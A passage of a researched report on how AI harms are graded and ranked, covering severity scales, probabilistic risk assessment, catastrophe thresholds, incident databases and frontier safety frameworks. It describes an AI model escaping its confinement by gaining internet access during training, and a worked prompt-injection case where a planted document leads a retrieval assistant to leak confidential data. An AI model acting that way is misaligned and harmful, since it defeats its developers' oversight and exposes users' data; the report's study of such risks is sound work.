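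| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Limited restrictions at most | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions on thousands of people | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
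| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major violations affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting up to millions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Complete abolition of rights | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that becomes permanent |

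The other six categories are infrastructure, property, the environment, harmful content, unequal treatment and privacy. When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied.

The scale treats harms in the same row as equally severe. The $25 million Arup fraud counts as substantial, as does the death of one child. Election interference counts as minor, as does a severe injury or the loss of $10,000. A leak of personal data about 1.1 million people counts as severe, one level above an accident that kills 99 people.

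The implied price of a life also changes from level to level. One death is equivalent to $1 million at the bottom of the substantial level, while a million deaths are equivalent to $10 billion, or $10,000 each, at the top of the severe level. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The US Department of Transportation has recently valued each avoided death at about $13 million when weighing the cost of safety rules. At that price a million deaths would amount to $13 trillion, so a purely financial disaster can reach the top level with less than a hundredth of the damage that a lethal one needs.

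Mylius did not intend the levels to be compared across categories. He claims only that they give a relative measure within each one. That is enough for an incident database, where a user can look at deaths and privacy separately. But the survey's instruction to take the highest level across all ten categories makes sense only if a level 4 for privacy is about as bad as a level 4 for deaths.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same severity level as 100 million deaths rather than one million, and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. They also say that small changes to the anchors could move some risks across the 10% threshold they use when reporting the chance of catastrophe. Their defence is that they used the best rubric they could find, which is fair because without one each expert would have used their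 own definition of "severe". Still, a rating on this scale is hard to interpret without knowing which column of the rubric the expert had in mind.

The ten categories also omit psychological harm, so a rater can count the distress of a person in a faked intimate image only by recording it under content, rights or privacy. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates reported cases on a later version of the scale, has added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and "epistemic harm", which concerns people's knowledge and beliefs. Because the tracker rates one incident at a time, it cannot capture harm that builds up over many events, such as the loss of jobs.

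### Tracing a path from hazard to harm

The survey's experts judged each risk as a whole. Engineers who assess nuclear plants and spacecraft instead break an accident into steps, estimate the chance of each step and combine the results. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, became prominent during the Apollo space programme. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a procedure for general-purpose AI, with a spreadsheet that guides the assessor.

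The adaptation is difficult because an AI model has no pumps or valves with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. They therefore use broad bands instead of exact probabilities and require assessors to record the reasons for every estimate.

An assessor begins with a list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the things it can reach (such as the internet or a payment account) and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, the assessor considers what would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level, and looks for harm from both competence, where the system does something dangerous well, and incompetence, where it does something useful badly. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to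 produce the larger harms, although standard tests mostly check for errors.

The assessor next traces a path from the system to the damage. In one example, an assistant answers questions by looking things up in a library of documents. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant adds it to the library. Later, the assistant retrieves the document while handling a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider. An assessor can find this path by working forward from the assistant's ability to take in documents, or backward from the leaked data to what must have happened before the leak.

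To get the likelihood of the whole path, the assessor multiplies the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. For the hospital ransomware attack described earlier, invented figures might be a 90% chance that a model can write the malware, a 20% chance that a gang then uses it on a hospital this year, and a 5% chance that a patient dies as a result. The product is 0.9%. Test results can inform the estimates for individual steps. If testers get past a model's safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence that a criminal could do the same.

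The assessor then places the outcome on one of six severity levels:

| Level | Deaths, from | Damage, from | Reference example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3 Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
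| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The death thresholds come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The first threshold is 21 deaths and the second is 21 × 34 = 714. Multiplying by 55, 89 and 144 in turn gives 39,270, about 3.5 million and about 503 million. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern, in which each step up is a larger multiple than the last, to reflect how harm from AI could cascade through society.

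Unlike the CSET-derived scale, this one puts a fairly consistent dollar value on a life, equating one death with $10 million at four of its six levels. The $40 billion at level 4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion, which would match that value and is closer to one of the framework's own examples for the level, a $500 billion loss. At level 6 the value drops to $800,000 per death, perhaps because 500 million deaths at $10 million each would come to roughly ten times all the private wealth in the world. The scale also treats 300 people being out of work for a year or more as equivalent to one death. Many people would reject that figure, but because it is explicit, they can propose another.

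Finally, a table converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The hospital death, with a severity of 1 and a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, gets a 3. An attack on a power grid that would kill 50,000 people, with a chance of 9 in a million, gets a 4. The expected number of deaths is 0.009 for the hospital case and 0.45 for the attack, so a difference of one point can reflect a fiftyfold difference in expected deaths. Because the levels stop at 9, a 1% chance of killing 500 million people gets the same score as a near certainty of killing them.

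When an assessor has several scenarios for one part of the system, the summary shows the highest risk level among them. If 19 scenarios score 1 and one scores 9, an average of 1.4 would hide the high-risk scenario. However, a system with one scenario at level 9 gets the same summary rating as a system with twelve, although a separate table counts them. A thorough team also tends to find worse scenarios than a careless one, so its system may look more dangerous.

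Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. People find it hard to tell one very small probability from another, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes against which to check an estimate. Multiplying the estimates compounds their errors, so if each of three steps could be wrong by a factor of ten, the product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The results are too rough to show that one system is slightly safer than another, but a critic can find the particular step that seems wrong, which is impossible with a single number for the whole risk.

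### Two risks that change places

Even when everyone agrees on the levels and the probabilities, the ranking depends on how an analyst summarises them. The experts in the survey divided 100 points among the five levels of the CSET-derived scale for each risk. Suppose they had produced these two results:

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0% |
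| Risk B | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 25% |

Risk A almost always does real damage but never causes a catastrophe. Risk B usually does little damage but causes a catastrophe one time in four. With the levels numbered from 1 to 5, the mean severity of A is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.20. The same calculation gives 2.55 for B, so A ranks first.

Suppose that a substantial harm costs $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $100 billion. Harms at the two lowest levels cost so little that they can be ignored.

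| Measure | Risk A | Risk B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 3.20 | 2.55 | A |
| Chance of at least substantial harm | 90% | 40% | A |
| Chance of catastrophe (tail probability) | 0% | 25% | B |
| Expected loss | $306 million | $25.05 billion | B |

B's expected loss is about 80 times A's, although its mean severity is lower. This happens because averaging the level numbers treats every step up as the same size, when each step here multiplies the loss by 100. Levels 3 and 5 average to level 4, which corresponds to a loss of $1 billion, but the average of $10 million and $100 billion is about $50 billion. Mean severity is therefore a poor guide to the total damage to expect, though it is a reasonable guide to how bad a typical outcome would be.

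Expected loss has its own weakness, because it depends almost entirely on the estimate for the worst level. In this example, A would catch up with B only if B's true chance of catastrophe were about 0.26% instead of 25%, with the difference moved to the negligible level. The size of B's lead is much less certain, because the catastrophic level has no upper limit. If a catastrophe cost $10 trillion, B's expected loss would be about $2.5 trillion.

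A government that must compensate victims every year has good reason to watch A, because A is much more likely to do substantial harm. The case for putting B first is strongest when nobody could recover from the catastrophe, because later good years would not make up for it.

### Official grading in Taiwan and China

Regulators usually want a rule that an official can apply to one product without a panel of experts. Taiwan's digital ministry (數位發展部) has such a rule, which classes an application as high-risk if it could seriously damage any one of six protected interests. Officials first judge this as if no laws or technical safeguards existed, then decide whether the existing protections are adequate.

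After a high-risk finding, the regulator must require warnings on the product, settle who is liable when something goes wrong, and set up a system of remedies, compensation or insurance. An official who can't tell whether serious harm is possible may record that uncertainty instead, but must then keep monitoring the application.

Because the assessment ignores safeguards, a company cannot escape the high-risk class by promising protections that might fail or that it might later remove. Each interest is judged separately, so a good record on privacy cannot offset a danger to life. However, an application is classed only as high-risk or not, and the ministry sets no numerical threshold for "serious". Its examples of serious property harm include refusing someone a credit rating with no explanation or appeal, and paralysing the national system for settling payments. An application that could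 do either is high-risk, and the label does not show which. The label also does not distinguish a medical device with a reliable automatic shut-off from one without.

A rule that needs only one positive finding is also prone to false alarms. Officials check each application for twenty types of risk. If they had a 5% chance of wrongly seeing serious harm in each type, and the mistakes were independent, a harmless application would have a 64% chance of being classed as high-risk. Real mistakes are probably not independent, which would lower that figure.

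China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025 by the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), has five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the level depends on where people use the application, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. These factors may indicate how much harm is possible, but none of them measures harm directly. The framework is not binding. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the framework calls on sector regulators to adapt the grading system to their own fields.

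On 15 July 2026 the committee published a draft standard that describes the method in more detail. It also has five levels, based on the probability of a risk and the severity of its impact, according to China Briefing, a business publication. The draft lists risks in five domains, which are computer systems, information, the physical world, human thinking and wider side effects, and ethics. The highest result that applies decides the overall level. Public comments are open until September 2027. Standards of this kind are usually voluntary, but Chinese regulators often use them to judge whether a company has complied with binding laws.

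Suppose a delivery robot rates as low risk (level 1) in four domains and as a major risk (level 4) in the physical world. Averaging the levels would give 1.6, close to the bottom of the scale. The strictest-finding rule makes the robot a major risk overall, which is right if it might run someone over. But a product with major findings in all five domains gets the same grade, and a company that fixes four of them gets no better grade until it fixes the fifth. The rule therefore gives companies little reason to work on anything but their worst problem.

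Taiwan and China also treat probability differently. If the chance of catastrophe from risk B fell from 25% to one in a million, a Taiwanese official would still have to class the application as high-risk because the harm would remain possible, while a Chinese official applying the draft standard could lower its grade. The Chinese approach rewards making disasters less likely, but it depends on probability estimates, which are least reliable for such disasters.

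### What counts as catastrophic

The threshold for calling harm "catastrophic" varies widely. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes an international electrical-safety standard under which any failure that kills more than one person is catastrophic. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting study by the Forecasting Research Institute, defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. It defined extinction separately, as a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

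A single event can therefore receive almost any severity grade, depending on the scale. The last column of this table gives the grades for a hypothetical attack in which terrorists kill 60 people with a chemical weapon after getting expert-level help from a frontier model.

| Source | Threshold for catastrophe | The attack that kills 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical-safety standard | Two or more deaths | Catastrophic |
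| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Catastrophic |
| CSET-derived scale | More than 1 million deaths, or at least $100 billion | Substantial, level 3 of 5 |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | 500 million deaths, or $400 trillion | Tragic, level 2 of 6 |
| Persuasion tournament | 10% of humanity, or about 800 million deaths | Far below the threshold |

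The definitions also differ in what they count. California's covers only a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Sixty separate deaths linked to chatbots over five years would not qualify. The tournament counted all deaths over five years but no financial losses. On the CSET-derived scale, an event can be a catastrophe even if no one dies.

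These differences partly reflect different purposes. California uses its definition to decide what companies must plan for and report, so a low threshold is sensible. The tournament's organisers wanted to know about threats to civilisation, and an event that killed 60 people would not be one. The different definitions make the resulting probabilities hard to compare. One person could consistently believe that an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance under California's definition and a one-in-a-million chance under the tournament's, so two published estimates that far apart need not reflect any disagreement about AI.

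### Setting limits on risk

A severity grade does not determine how much risk is too much. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The European Union and 27 countries announced that they would also work on thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) discusses three ways to set them: by the computation used in training, by what a model can do, or by the likelihood and impact of harm.

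Likelihood and impact come closest to what regulators care about, but estimates for events that have never happened may range too widely to set a usable threshold. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety. If a society would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of some disaster, and the estimates could be ten times too low, a developer should stop when the estimated risk reaches 1 in 100,000. They also advise comparing the risk with a suitable base case, because a model adds little danger if it provides information already available in library books.

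Most companies' thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons. Raman and colleagues argue that this is too narrow because large-scale discrimination and the erosion of democratic norms can also be intolerable. Their argument is reasonable, but these harms are harder to fit to a threshold because they usually build up through many small events. For example, a regulator can prohibit a model that would help someone make a nerve agent, but it is much less clear how many unfairly refused loans would justify withdrawing a model from the market.

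Wasil and colleagues propose putting the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show regulators that each major risk stays below a set limit. They offer these numbers as illustrations:

| Example limit | Risks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons; cyberattacks that threaten national security; widespread loss of control; other major threats to national security |
| 1 in 10,000 | Widespread discrimination; misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions |
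| 1 in 1,000 | Unprecedented concentration of power; economic shock |

Wasil and colleagues say the numbers are not a ranking, but the numbers show how much judgement such limits require. Under these limits, society would accept a hundred times more risk from concentrated power than from biological weapons, while the CSET-derived scale puts permanent authoritarian rule on the same level as a million deaths. The limits also have no time period. If each applied to one developer for one year, 20 developers operating at the limit of 1 in 100,000 for 50 years would together create about a 1% chance of disaster.

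This proposal is based on practice in nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect damage to its core less than once in 10,000 years. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have core damage about once a century. Nuclear engineers can support such a claim with data on how often each part fails. AI developers cannot get the same support from testing. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and nobody can run trials of a biological attack. Wasil and colleagues would therefore also accept evidence about how a model works internally and how its developers built it. They acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' inner workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen such a case.

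The panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave every risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards. That is at least 50 times the loosest limit in the table. The comparison is rough because the panel could count a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, while Wasil and colleagues describe each disaster in words.

Nuclear regulation also offers a relative limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the risk of death from reactor accidents at or below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. An equivalent rule for AI might limit the risk from AI-assisted epidemics to a small fraction of the risk from natural ones. Regulators could estimate the natural risk, which is already familiar, from historical records, but they would still need to estimate the risk that AI adds.

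## What recorded incidents show

Ranking past AI harms requires a record of them, but no government publishes a complete one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that mandatory reporting is narrow. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but does not require anyone to publish the reports. California's SB 53 covers only a few frontier developers and the most serious events. Researchers therefore rely on public databases, which editors compile mostly from news stories.

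### How a news story becomes an incident

Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or official notice to the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. An editor then decides whether the submission describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, actual or near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They don't rule on whether an allegation is true.

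Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A case can qualify if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't qualify, because its own safeguard worked. Editors also normally leave out forecasts, failed benchmark tests and laboratory demonstrations of an attack.

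A later lawsuit over the same event becomes another report on the existing incident, so heavy press coverage doesn't inflate the count. However, a coordinated campaign can also count as one incident. The theft from Arup and the weeks of abusive images from Grok could each count once, although the theft harmed one company and the images harmed a great many people. Editors may also record a campaign and one of its attacks separately, which counts the same damage twice.

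### How the tracker rates severity

The database had about 1,600 incidents at the latest count on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page. For the MIT AI Incident Tracker, the company Arcola AI uses a language model to rate each incident from its reports. The model rates 13 kinds of harm on the CSET-derived scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Negligible" includes no harm at all, so a fatal car crash would normally get a 1 for privacy.

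Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's data from 10 June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents and ten kinds of harm. Each incident belongs to one risk domain:

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
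| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

For each kind of harm, the model gives each incident separate ratings for direct damage, indirect damage and damage it infers from the description. Most ratings are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were rated negligible and 10 were rated at the top level. In the version of the scale that the expert survey used, the top level starts at $100 billion, so ten such incidents would have cost at least $1 trillion in total, which is hard to believe. The model may have overrated some of them, or the tracker's top level may start lower.

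The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how reliable these ratings are. Two AI researchers independently rated ten incidents on ten kinds of harm. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.31, which by convention is only "fair". Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Several language models agreed with the pair's final consensus at least as well as the two researchers had agreed with each other.

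So the models may be about as good as people at this task, but people aren't very consistent at it. Kappa can also be low when nearly all ratings fall at one level, even if the raters usually agree. Ten incidents are too few to settle the matter, and a larger validation study is planned. Some of the disagreement comes from the incident reports. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), cited by Vei and colleagues, whose ranking method is described below, found in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that curators often rated the same incident differently because the information was incomplete.

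### Ranking harms with a Lorenz curve

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, tried to rank kinds of harm without assuming how many times worse a severe harm is than a mild one. They adapted the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show income inequality. It plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20% and so on. This requires amounts that can be added up, but severity classes only have an order, so Vei and colleagues plot the rank of each class instead. The horizontal axis gives the share of incidents at or below a class, and the vertical axis gives the rank of that class divided by the number of classes. The score is the area under the curve.

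Suppose there are three severity classes and ten incidents each of fraud and injury:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Points on the curve | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5 | 3 | 2 | (0, 0), (0.5, 0.33), (0.8, 0.67), (1, 1) | 0.40 |
| Injury | 1 | 3 | 6 | (0, 0), (0.1, 0.33), (0.4, 0.67), (1, 1) | 0.67 |

The area divides into three strips, each as wide as the share of incidents in its class, with average heights of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. For fraud, the area is 0.5 × 1/6 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 5/6 = 0.40. The same calculation for injury gives 0.67, so injury ranks first.

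Vei and colleagues applied the method to 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85. Physical harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51. They concluded that political and physical harms need urgent attention.

The annotations didn't include severity levels, so Vei and colleagues ranked nine groups of victims and used the victim's rank as the severity. Artists are at the bottom, businesses and investors are third and fourth, and government and the general public are at the top. They call this order illustrative. A score of 0.85 means that the average victim of political harm was slightly above rank 8 of 9. Financial harm was spread fairly evenly over the nine groups, and an even spread always scores 0.5. The amount of money lost doesn't affect the score, so a company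 that lost $100 would count the same as one that lost $100 million.

The score is an average, although Vei and colleagues describe it as a measure of how concentrated harm is. It is calculated by subtracting one half from the average rank and dividing the result by the number of classes. If all ten frauds in the example were mild, they would be as concentrated as possible but would get the lowest possible score, 0.17. Like mean severity, the score treats every step up in severity as the same size.

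The ranking of harms barely changed when Vei and colleagues swapped neighbouring victim groups up to five times, or when they randomly deleted up to 80% of the annotations. This suggests that small errors have little effect on the ranking. But someone who disagrees with the order of the groups could get very different scores, since the score for political harm could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on that order.

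Giudici and colleagues later applied the same score to the MIT tracker, which does have severity ratings. They also calculated an index of how unevenly incidents are spread over the five levels, combining the direct, indirect and inferred ratings. The middle column below shows their scores for direct harm converted back into average ratings.

| Kind of harm | Score, direct harm | Average direct rating | Unevenness index |
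|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 1.40 | 0.370 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 1.37 | 0.378 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Differential treatment | 0.305 | 1.33 | 0.387 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 1.14 | 0.420 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Property | 0.260 | 1.06 | 0.450 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 1.01 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.461 |

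The earlier result for political harm was not replicated here. Harm to democracy ranks sixth, below financial harm, which ranks first if the inferred ratings are used instead. The averages also reflect how often a kind of harm occurs more than how severe it is. Physical harm averages only 1.14 because most AI incidents don't injure anyone, although the data include a 2018 aviation incident with a direct physical rating of 4.

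The unevenness index almost exactly reverses the order, with environmental harm first and malicious content last. A high value in this table mostly reflects a lack of recorded harm. Environmental harm comes first because nearly every incident is rated negligible for it. If all of them were, the index would be 0.462. In an earlier version of the tracker, MIT found only one incident with a direct environmental rating above negligible. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination, but warn that a high value does not in itself indicate greater severity.

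### More incidents, but of what?

The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index 2026, as quoted by Globaia. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that people caused intentionally. The share caused by systems that were not capable or robust enough fell. Tools that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. In an earlier MIT analysis, incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

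These records do not prove that AI is becoming more dangerous to use. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report it. For example, if reported voice-cloning scams doubled from 40 to 80 while users of cloning tools grew from 10 million to 40 million, reported scams per million users would halve, from four to two, even though more people had lost money. If journalists had also become more likely to report such scams, the true rate would have fallen further.

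Mengesha and colleagues' case study concerns conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. A language model searching the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents in 2024, each a single suicide, and twelve in 2025. The twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm, because some records summarised many conversations. Incidents therefore increased sixfold, but cases increased at least five-thousandfold, and most of that increase in cases probably reflects better information.

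### What never reaches the databases

Reporting to these databases is voluntary and depends heavily on the press. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms. In its roundup for February to April, the AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges that deepfake scams feature prominently in its new records because they do so in the news. It also stresses the value of reporting in languages other than English, since scammers often exploit people or institutions that only locals would recognise.

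The choice of database also matters. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. More than two-thirds came from a monitor that groups news reports about AI and is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

Companies do little to fill the gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 of the incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. For half of the incidents, they had not disclosed that type of risk either beforehand or in their next regular filing. Disclosure was rarest for damage to public information, democratic processes and the distribution of power, where filings covered the type of risk in only 2% of cases,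 compared with 67% for system failures. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. Neither the filing before the changes nor the one after mentioned a risk of that type. American law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and damage to another country's press may never affect the finances of Google's owner.

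The gradual harms that the tracker cannot capture rarely enter the database. If 10,000 employers each use AI to avoid hiring one junior worker, there may be no event for a journalist to report. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 incidents from May to July, and its roundup lists only five under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. This low number is only weak evidence that such harms are small.

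Adding up the tracker's categories can count the same incident more than once. A deepfake of a real person, for example, could fall under malicious content, privacy and psychological harm. Counting each incident once, by its worst rating, would avoid this but hide its other harms.

### A training pause and the disasters nobody has recorded

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. It was the company's second pause, and Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that earlier security improvements had not been enough. There was little recorded harm, but the company was worried because its safety case, the structured argument that the work was safe enough, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (statement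 quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, this is a borderline incident. Editors usually exclude failures that stay inside testing, and a failure counts as a near harm only if something external interrupted a credible chain of events leading to harm. Even if they included it, a severity rating based on the damage would place it near the bottom of the scale.

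The concern was what could happen next time. In the method that traces a path from hazard to harm, a model escaping its confinement would be one step toward loss of control. The September event gave assessors reason to raise their estimate of how likely that step is, although the later steps did not happen. Air-safety investigators study near-collisions for the same reason. A ranking based only on past damage would put this event below a routine scam, even though it may be better evidence of the chance of a catastrophe.

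Incident records provide especially little information about disasters that have never happened. If AI had the same chance every year of killing more than a million people, ten years without such an event would rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 26%. Even this weak limit depends on the plainly false assumption that AI systems were as dangerous in 2016 as in 2026.

### Which of the four categories the records can rank

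Incident data are most useful for property and personal safety. An analyst can rank known thefts and frauds by money lost, and physical harms by the number of deaths and injuries, with reasonable confidence. The totals will still be too low because victims of fraud often don't report it. Psychological injury is harder to rank than a car crash because its cause is often disputed.

For social ethics, the records support only a partial ranking. Abusive content and violations of civil rights are common in these records and have the highest average direct ratings in the tracker. But those averages depend on frequency as well as severity, two experts agreed only modestly on judgements used in the ratings, and slow damage to public trust or democracy rarely produces a separate incident. The political score in *AI Harmonics* cannot fill that gap, because it depends on an illustrative ranking of victims.

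National security is the one category of harm whose severity cannot be ranked from incident data. Governments and companies have reasons to conceal successful spying, and most of what is public about the Claude espionage campaign comes from Anthropic. The most severe possibilities, such as a biological attack carried out with AI's help, do not appear in the records. Ranking the four categories against one another would also require a common scale for money, rights and lives, which incident data do not provide.

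## What trials and capability tests show about weapons and cyberattacks

Incident databases contain no biological attack carried out with AI's help, so evidence about the risk has to come from work done before an attack happens. Developers test whether their models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and researchers run trials to see whether people do better with a model than without one.

### Why a few harms get special tests

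Biological weapons worry the industry most. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost every AI leader its reporters ask in private names the same fear, a pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. Axios describes this scenario as plausible but not likely. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with senior executives at Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter warning of biological weapons made with AI's help.

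The kind of damage a risk could cause is a better reason for special tests than shared fear, which is weak evidence of danger. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, picks out risks whose damage can cascade, is out of proportion to the attacker's resources, or is hard to contain. The Arup fraud had none of these properties, and other companies could learn from it. The first engineered epidemic could be a disaster, so waiting for incidents would be a bad way to learn about that risk.

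### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a test result that commits a developer to specific safeguards, whether or not any harm has occurred. METR's template includes one for models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks without human help, for no more than human experts would cost. In testing, a model reaches this threshold if it solves, at least half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

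Before developing such a model, the company needs security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities. The company also runs lighter tests during training, for example each time the effective computation doubles, to avoid passing the threshold without noticing. METR offers this as an illustration and does not endorse the numbers.

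A test result near the threshold can be misleading. Suppose testers use 20 challenges and the model's true success rate is 55%, which is over the threshold. The model would solve fewer than ten of them about a quarter of the time, and the company would conclude that it needed no new safeguards. Developers can allow for this by adding safeguards at a lower score, such as 40%, though this would also restrict some models that don't need it.

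### Which harms have thresholds

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks that developers must always assess. METR's template defines them as follows:

- **CBRN:** enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
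- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The companies' lists only partly match. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has four thresholds. A model crosses the lower biology threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them. The higher one concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

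Anthropic's third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that automates research. Anthropic expects that faster research could make all the other threats develop very quickly, though it is not a harm in itself.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework groups its thresholds under misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The misuse group includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and, since September 2025, harmful manipulation.

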